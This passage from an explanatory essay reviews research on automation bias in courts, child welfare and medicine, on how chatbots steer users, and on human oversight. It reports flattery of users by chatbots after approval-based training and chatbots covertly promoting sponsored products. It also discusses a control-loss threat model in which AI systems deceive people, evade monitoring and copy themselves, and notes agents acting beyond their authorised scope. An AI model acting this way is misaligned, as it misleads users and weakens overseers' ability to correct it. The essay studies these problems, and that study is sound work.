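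*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a recent review, makes the tool look more influential than it was. It reports that judges in the treatment group followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In the trial's own figures, 70% is how often commissioners who had not seen the recommendations made decisions that matched them. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the tool, which raised it by only five or six percentage points.

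It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because a court learns how someone behaves on a signature bond only if it grants one. The trial's random design partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 25 get cash bail, and 15 of those released on a signature bond reoffend in the first group but only 12 in the second. Because the groups are random, about equally many people in each would have reoffended if everyone had received a signature bond. The second group's cash bail decisions must therefore have covered about three more people who would have reoffended, so that group's decisions were more accurate. Researchers can thus calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

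Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent offences. They describe their data as interim and the analysis as an illustration of the method. They also found that following the tool in every case would have been worse than the commissioners' own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

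Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in the summary of their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, saying that the tool changed decisions modestly and did not change outcomes. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner saw the sheet, a fairly large shift for that group, and bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Over the whole trial, 28% of people were accused of a new crime when the sheet was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference well within what chance could produce.

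Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result: the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to deter only about 5% of those arrested, while the rest would have behaved the same under either decision. If the second reason is right, no tool could have improved outcomes much, however accurate it was or however well the commissioners used it. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how judges would handle a good tool, though it strongly supports the claim that a weak tool can change a court's decisions without improving outcomes.

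Risk tools have also had modest influence in other courts, where judges often override them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time. Victoria Angelova and co-authors studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they paid attention to case details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. But extra information can also cause errors. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct.

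### A faulty score in child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County's hotline tool created a rare natural test of automation bias. The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often reading zero where the records showed something else, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 referrals.

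The tool affected which calls the workers investigated. Their choices followed its scores more closely after its introduction, although they still investigated about 45% of calls, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. Among calls whose correct score required a "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This increase combines the effects of the score and the approval rule, which cannot be separated using the data.

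However, the workers didn't follow the faulty scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good decisions, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

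The 57% is nine points below the overall rate, so workers had some ability to spot a false alarm. But they still investigated most of the families the tool had labelled by mistake, even though the correct records were on the same computer. Many of these families probably had real scores just below 18, and workers might have investigated them anyway, so nobody can tell how many investigations the label caused.

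Calls that qualified for the "mandatory" label were equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, it is unclear why investigations of such calls rose when workers began using the tool. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the finding about very large errors may be based on few cases.

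De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the calls themselves, could open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool's errors also came from a fault in how it read data that the workers could read correctly. A subtler error, such as a false pattern the model had learned from old cases, would be much harder for them to notice.

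### Radiologists and endoscopists

Medical image reading has produced some of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from AI. After ten correct suggestions, the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience greatly reduced the effect but didn't come close to removing it. However, no patient was waiting for the result, and a hospital would not tolerate a tool with an error rate anywhere near the study's 30%.

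AI can still improve breast cancer screening overall. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The trial did not measure automation bias, which may have been common. A good enough tool can improve overall results while leading its users into errors they would not have made alone.

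Professionals need their own skills to recognise a tool's bad advice, but using the tool may weaken those skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

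The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop can't be explained by trainees failing to learn. But three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's signal and searched less actively without it, a habit that might fade quickly if the software were removed. The study also compared different patients at different times, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those done with AI, up from 795), so tiredness could explain some of the difference. Randomly withholding the tool from some doctors for several months would show much more reliably whether using it caused the drop.

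The reliance measures would not detect this kind of loss. In the earlier example, the person was right at first in 40 of the cases where the tool was wrong, and kept their answer in 20 of them. If their skill faded so that they were right at first in only 20 cases, and they still kept half of those answers, they would catch only 10 of the tool's errors, but relative self-reliance would still be 50%.

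### How large automation bias is in real institutions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias among lawyers. They are right about its extreme form, in which people simply obey the tool, since commissioners reject a quarter of a tool's recommendations and hotline workers decline a third of "mandatory" investigations.

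An override rate can't rule out automation bias, because the bias concerns which advice people follow. A judge could reject 30% of recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues separated cases where the tool recommended cash bail from those where it didn't, and found no clear sign that seeing the advice made commissioners better at overriding it correctly. Courts are also a favourable setting for resisting automation bias. Judges act in public, answer for their decisions and hear from lawyers on both sides, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that social accountability reduces the bias. A clerk who approves hundreds of files a day has none of these safeguards, and in the worst cases may approve files without assessing them at all.

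Automation bias is probably small where professionals have their own evidence, know how to do the job without the tool and have time to think, and it can be large where they don't. The mammography experiment fits this, since the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. The reassuring field results may not last, because they come mainly from people who had worked for years without a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool is introduced will do as well, and no published result from the hotline shows whether they do.

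### What explanations and forced reflection do

In experiments, explaining a tool's advice more often makes people agree with the tool in general than helps them catch bad advice. An explanation should help a professional catch bad advice when, for instance, it shows that a high score depends on an arrest that the defendant's lawyer has just shown to be a mistake. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list the factors behind a prediction with explanations that show similar examples. People shown examples accepted correct advice more often than people shown lists of factors, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people given no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, but this is the pattern we would expect if examples made people more compliant without improving their judgement.

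*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar limit. Adding explanations in plain language improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be chance. If a tool is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve the overall reliance figure, whether or not they have become better at spotting errors. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

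The underlying evidence may be more useful than an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to check the evidence. The finding fits what happened in Allegheny County, where the tool gave no explanation but workers had the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the software fault, but might equally have persuaded workers they didn't need to look at the data.

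Forcing people to think before they accept advice works better in experiments. This approach, called cognitive forcing, keeps people from just clicking through, for example by making them answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty and several kinds of explanation among those that had no effect. Each entry rests on only a few experiments, and people may resist the methods that work. When Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in 2021, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs also take time, which a hotline with calls waiting or a hospital that bought the software to save labour may not want to spend.

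Many institutions already make professionals reflect on their decisions, but only when they disagree with the tool. The hotline worker has to persuade a supervisor before she can close a case scored 18, but she doesn't have to justify investigating it. That may be sensible if missing a case of abuse is much worse than investigating needlessly. But guarding against automation bias requires the opposite arrangement, because this one makes the worker think hardest when she is about to reject the tool's advice.

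## How chatbots and AI assistants steer their users

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's errors because they had heard the calls and could open the records. People who ask a chatbot about a private problem rarely have a second source to check its answers against, and the chatbot has only their account to work from.

### One answer in place of a list

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend is manipulative. A search engine would return a page of links, some contradicting each other, and he would have to choose which to read and believe. The chatbot narrows his choice to a single answer, though he can reverse this by asking for other views if he thinks to.

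A chatbot also adapts its answer to the user. Someone who reads a general article about manipulative partners has to judge whether it fits their own case. A chatbot's answer uses the details the user has just typed, so it sounds like the opinion of someone who has looked into the matter, though it draws on only one side of the story.

He then asks for a message to send her. If the first answer was wrong, the draft will probably repeat the mistake, and he can send it unchanged. A friend who gave him the same bad advice would still leave him to write the message, and he might change his mind while writing it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and co-authors in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. An assistant with access to his accounts could also send the message without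 his reading it.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

A chatbot can come to side with its users even if no one at the company wants it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and first trains it to imitate good responses from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in X's formula shape a feed.

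Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious mistake in the costs, and the reward is a score for soundness plus a weighted chance of a thumbs-up. With invented numbers:

| Response | Soundness | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward with approval weight 1 | Reward with approval weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Praises the plan | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

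Doubling the weight on approval makes praise the higher-rewarded response, even though the soundness scores stay the same. A new weight in a feed reorders the posts, whereas training a chatbot changes the model itself, so a tendency to agree can carry over to other subjects and to users who never rate anything.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot began praising almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI adds that the chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Pleasing users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

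OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead. It had no specific test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April it had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

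The trial with users was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people like flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings, because the update combined several changes. OpenAI offered only an early assessment that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

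### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for these outcomes:

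- reality distortion potential, when Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion;
- value judgment distortion potential, when a user leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person;
- action distortion potential, when a user leaves personally important decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to that partner.

They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so there is potential for harm even if the doctor is excellent. Likewise, a man who has Claude write all his messages to his girlfriend counts as a case of action distortion potential, even if every message expresses exactly what he means.

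To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

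Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion potential is the most common kind at the lower levels and the rarest at the severe level, probably because a severe rating requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Roughly 1 in 300 conversations overall involved a severely vulnerable user.

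The severe rates are less certain than they look. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Opus rated about 1,100 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about half of those 1,100 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations would probably miss such a rare error. The method also missed some cases. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of conversations rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

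Reality distortion potential came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and less often from Claude inventing facts. In some severe cases, users described everyday events such as technical glitches as proof that people were spying on them, and Claude agreed. Action distortion potential often involved Claude writing complete scripts. Some users asked at every step what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

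Anthropic stresses in its summary that users asked for this help and were not passively manipulated. That fits the transcripts, but the conclusion is also convenient for Anthropic, which decides through training whether Claude goes along with such requests.

In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some of these users said the message "wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't tell it.

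Users can rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they rated those with moderate or severe potential of any kind more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or acted against their values. The result for value judgments is doubtful because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

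Training on these ratings alone could therefore encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response and supplies a reward for training. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 responses and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random, so this model neither encouraged the problem much nor corrected it.

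The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues measured this using over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations that long. The share rose within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. They couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

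Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four researchers worked there, including the project's leader. The study includes findings unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their classification prompts so that others could apply them to other chatbots. But outsiders can't read the conversations. A single conversation also doesn't show what the user did afterwards or would have believed without Claude. A loyal friend might have agreed just as readily. However, Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and co-authors (2025) in which talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others.

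### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The Claude study mostly concerns people who wanted agreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds when instructed to. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

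| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

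The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Long, quick replies may also give readers less chance to think of objections.

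Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had. Ordinary chatbot users also receive long, instant answers, and they may be no better at spotting the errors.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI conversation raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

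Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, a new donation decision showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

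These experiments measure what AI can do when someone tells it to persuade, which is different from how an ordinary assistant behaves. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, usually for about a quarter of an hour, and people may be harder to persuade when they could close the window. But they may be easier to persuade if they talk to the same assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

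### Evidence that assistants help

Persuasion by chatbots can also correct mistaken beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and co-authors in which language models persuaded people to adopt such theories. Whether a model weakens or strengthens these beliefs seems to depend largely on its instructions.

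Luettgau and co-authors found in a 2026 paper that conversational AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as self-directed internet search". Because people can already search, this finding favours chatbots mainly for people who wouldn't otherwise have searched, or who save time by asking.

The results for personal advice are less encouraging. In a randomised trial published in 2025 by Luettgau and co-authors, people readily followed an AI's advice, but it did not detectably improve their well-being in a lasting way. Anthropic describes most Claude conversations as helpful and productive, and that may well be true, but its study measured only the potential for harm. The clearest evidence that AI improves decisions still comes from specialised tools such as the Swedish breast-screening software, whose results doctors could check against actual cancers.

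### Sponsored answers

A chatbot can also steer people towards whatever a company has paid to promote. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest.

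| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

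Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. These scores are then averaged. The group that saw labels may have scored low partly because the question asked about bias, and some people did not think of an openly labelled advertisement as bias.

Putting sponsored books first and moving from a search page to a chatbot each had little effect. Most of the increase came from what the chatbot wrote about the books. The warning and labels reduced it by 5.7 points, which could be chance, but the results are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so they don't show that labels are ineffective. The warning and labels clearly didn't bring choices back to the level of the search page, though.

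The stakes were low, since participants were choosing a book they could swap for a dollar, and more than 60% in every group did. This may have made them easy to steer, and the same chatbot might have less influence over the choice of a car. Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books.

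### When a shopping agent chooses first

A shopping agent is an assistant that looks through a shop and picks a product for the user. Suppose a shop sells 400 staplers. Its search page shows eight, the agent picks one, and the user confirms the purchase. The user has judged one stapler without seeing the other seven on the page or the 392 that the page left out. A confirmation prompt lets the user refuse the agent's choice, but it doesn't show the options the agent rejected.

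In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out how AI agents choose products. Agents running on three 2025 models saw eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose some brands of stapler.

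If millions of people used the same agent, such habits could concentrate sales on a few products. The experiment probably exaggerates this, because its instructions described a shopper with no particular requirements and asked for something suitable for a typical person. An agent with information about its user's tastes would presumably make more varied choices.

A product's position on the page also affected how often agents chose it. Under the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight otherwise identical products about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. An unbiased agent would choose each 12.5% of the time. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference.

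All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most, so a seller can't rely on one best position. Before an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen more often from the bottom row. The change could have led its users to receive different products for the same requests.

Shopping agents were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", whereas labels didn't reliably deter the human readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. An agent could therefore protect its user from some advertising, unless the company that runs the agent is also paid to promote the products. Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions to appeal to agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI do this for a product, its share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests.

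Agents can save people a lot of searching, and newer models made fewer mistakes than older ones on simple tests. But when the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 still failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time. A user who saw only the agent's choice would not know a cheaper one existed without checking the shop's own page.

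## How influence differs from loss of oversight

A shopping agent that offers its user one stapler out of 400 leaves her almost no choice, yet the company that runs the agent may know exactly which products it favours and be able to change that overnight. How strongly a system steers people is separate from whether anyone can still correct it, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

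### Two questions to ask about a system

A system steers a person if it makes them more likely to choose one option over another. Humans keep oversight of the system as long as a responsible person can in practice notice what it is doing, correct it and stop it.

Influence and loss of oversight call for different evidence. Finding out whether a system steers people's choices usually takes a randomised experiment. Oversight concerns the people responsible for the system, who usually work for its operator, and an organisation can test much of it with a drill. The organisation introduces a known fault, then records who finds it, how long that takes and whether that person has the authority to fix it.

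| | A responsible person can notice, correct and stop it | No responsible person can |
|---|---|---|
| It steers people strongly | A video feed that steers millions of viewers, and whose operator can change the ranking tomorrow | A university admissions tool whose scores sway the committee, while nobody compares scores across applicants or can get the supplier to fix them |
| It steers hardly anyone | A factory robot with a working stop button | The same robot with a dead stop button and no other way to halt it in time |

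Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use both the robot and the admissions tool as examples. They suggest that an admissions tool may not need a stop button, as long as a person can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. In the table's version, the committee can still disregard a score, but its reports have no effect. Each override helps one applicant, while the same fault keeps lowering the scores of others whose files nobody questions.

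Operators sometimes correct systems that steer many people. X cut the weight it gives to replies, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update within days. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem only after the release, so the company's oversight was imperfect but not lost.

Most real systems fall somewhere between the cells. Noticing a problem, correcting it and stopping the system can also fail separately. For example, being able to switch a system off in a second helps an operator little if complaints never reach anyone who could do so.

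### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only by meeting four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work, or the organisation ignores the person's actions by default |
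| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the system, its risks and the effects of each possible intervention | Nobody tells the person that the system's error rate has doubled |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that the person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests | A racist overseer of an admissions system overrides high rankings for people of colour |

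An overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions, but Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. A robot that could crush someone presumably requires more effective oversight than a tool that sorts applications.

In their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so someone whose stop button does not work is not to blame for the accident. People seem to share this view when they judge themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. The finding concerns participants' perceptions rather than their actual knowledge, but an overseer who feels ignorant and powerless may well stop looking for problems.

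The condition about intentions makes the feed in the first table hard to classify. Its operator has the power, data and staff to change the ranking, but if it earns more from long sessions, it may not intend to reduce the harm they do. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, its oversight of that harm would then be ineffective, even though nobody has lost the ability to notice, correct or stop it. It seems better to keep unwillingness separate from loss of oversight, because the remedies differ. A fine can give an unwilling operator a reason to change the ranking, but it wouldn't help if nobody were able to change it.

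### How influence can erode oversight

When a recommender system steers a viewer's choices, its operator can still change the feed. Influence threatens oversight when it affects the overseers or people whose complaints they rely on.

An overseer's knowledge is the most vulnerable of the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that anchoring can distort it when an overseer sees a score before reading the file. Automation bias also weakens it. When a system works well for months, people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks, and when nothing bad follows they can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues therefore list automation bias as a threat to self-control and intentions as well as knowledge.

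Narrowing can affect overseers too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select which outputs a person reviews, for instance by setting aside job applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the reviewer has more time for doubtful cases. But if the selecting software has the same blind spot as the system it checks, the reviewer will never see the cases that matter. Like someone scrolling through a feed, the reviewer could judge everything on the screen well but would not know what had been left out.

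An overseer's intentions can weaken without any persuasion. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand to avoid explaining the decision. A manager who must hire the best candidates and guard against unfair software may find that these duties conflict. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct influence in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. As people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

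Causal power is the hardest condition for influence to erode, since persuading a person does not remove their ability to stop the system. The overview by Sterz and colleagues lists only one threat to it, time pressure, as when a person has a split second to overrule the system. Dependence may be a slower threat. Suppose a hospital lets software plan its operating theatres and, over several years, loses everyone who could do the job by hand. Its managers can still switch the software off, but they would have to cancel operations. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, and the managers would presumably use it in an emergency, but they would probably tolerate many ordinary faults first.

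Overseers can also miss a system's influence over users, even if they are immune to it themselves. Operators learn about many faults from complaints and ratings, but users whom a chatbot has flattered or misled are slow to complain and often rate it well, as happened with both ChatGPT and Claude. The remedy is to test the system directly instead of asking the people it may have misled.

Overseers can protect themselves in similar ways. Sterz and colleagues recommend training overseers on real system errors and showing them the system's output only after they have formed their own opinion. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job with some autonomy should help overseers stay attentive and motivated, although no job design will stop an overseer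 who intends harm.

### The narrow definition of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three factors that would allow this: a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The system's relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans alone and copying itself. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not enough to enable loss of control.

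That judgement may soon be out of date. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It also warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. During 2026 developers reported cases of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. This differs from influence because an agent can do it without changing anyone's mind.

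Bengio and colleagues discuss influence in a separate chapter, on human autonomy, by which they mean the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. That chapter covers declining skills, automation bias and emotional dependence on chatbots. It makes sense to separate these from loss of oversight, because a doctor can lose skill while the software works as its makers intended, and an AI agent can escape its developer's supervision without affecting any user's judgement.

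This definition leaves open how control disappears, so it could cover a slow decline that became impossible to reverse. The three factors exclude most such cases, because they describe AI systems that actively undermine control. Bengio and colleagues don't deny that control could be lost gradually, but they give the possibility very little space. In a footnote, they set aside "passive" loss of control, where widespread adoption undermines human control through over-reliance, and refer readers to the autonomy chapter for a partial discussion. There they call the idea that individual losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems "highly speculative", and note that nobody has methods to detect it.

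The definition also leaves out simple software. Robodebt's calculations involved no general-purpose AI, and the Australian government could have ended the scheme at any time, so it was not loss of control in this sense, however badly officials oversaw it. Serious but reversible failures like this are a good reason to have a separate term, loss of oversight.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

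In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people who warn of losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because winning depends on luck, and humanity does not control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

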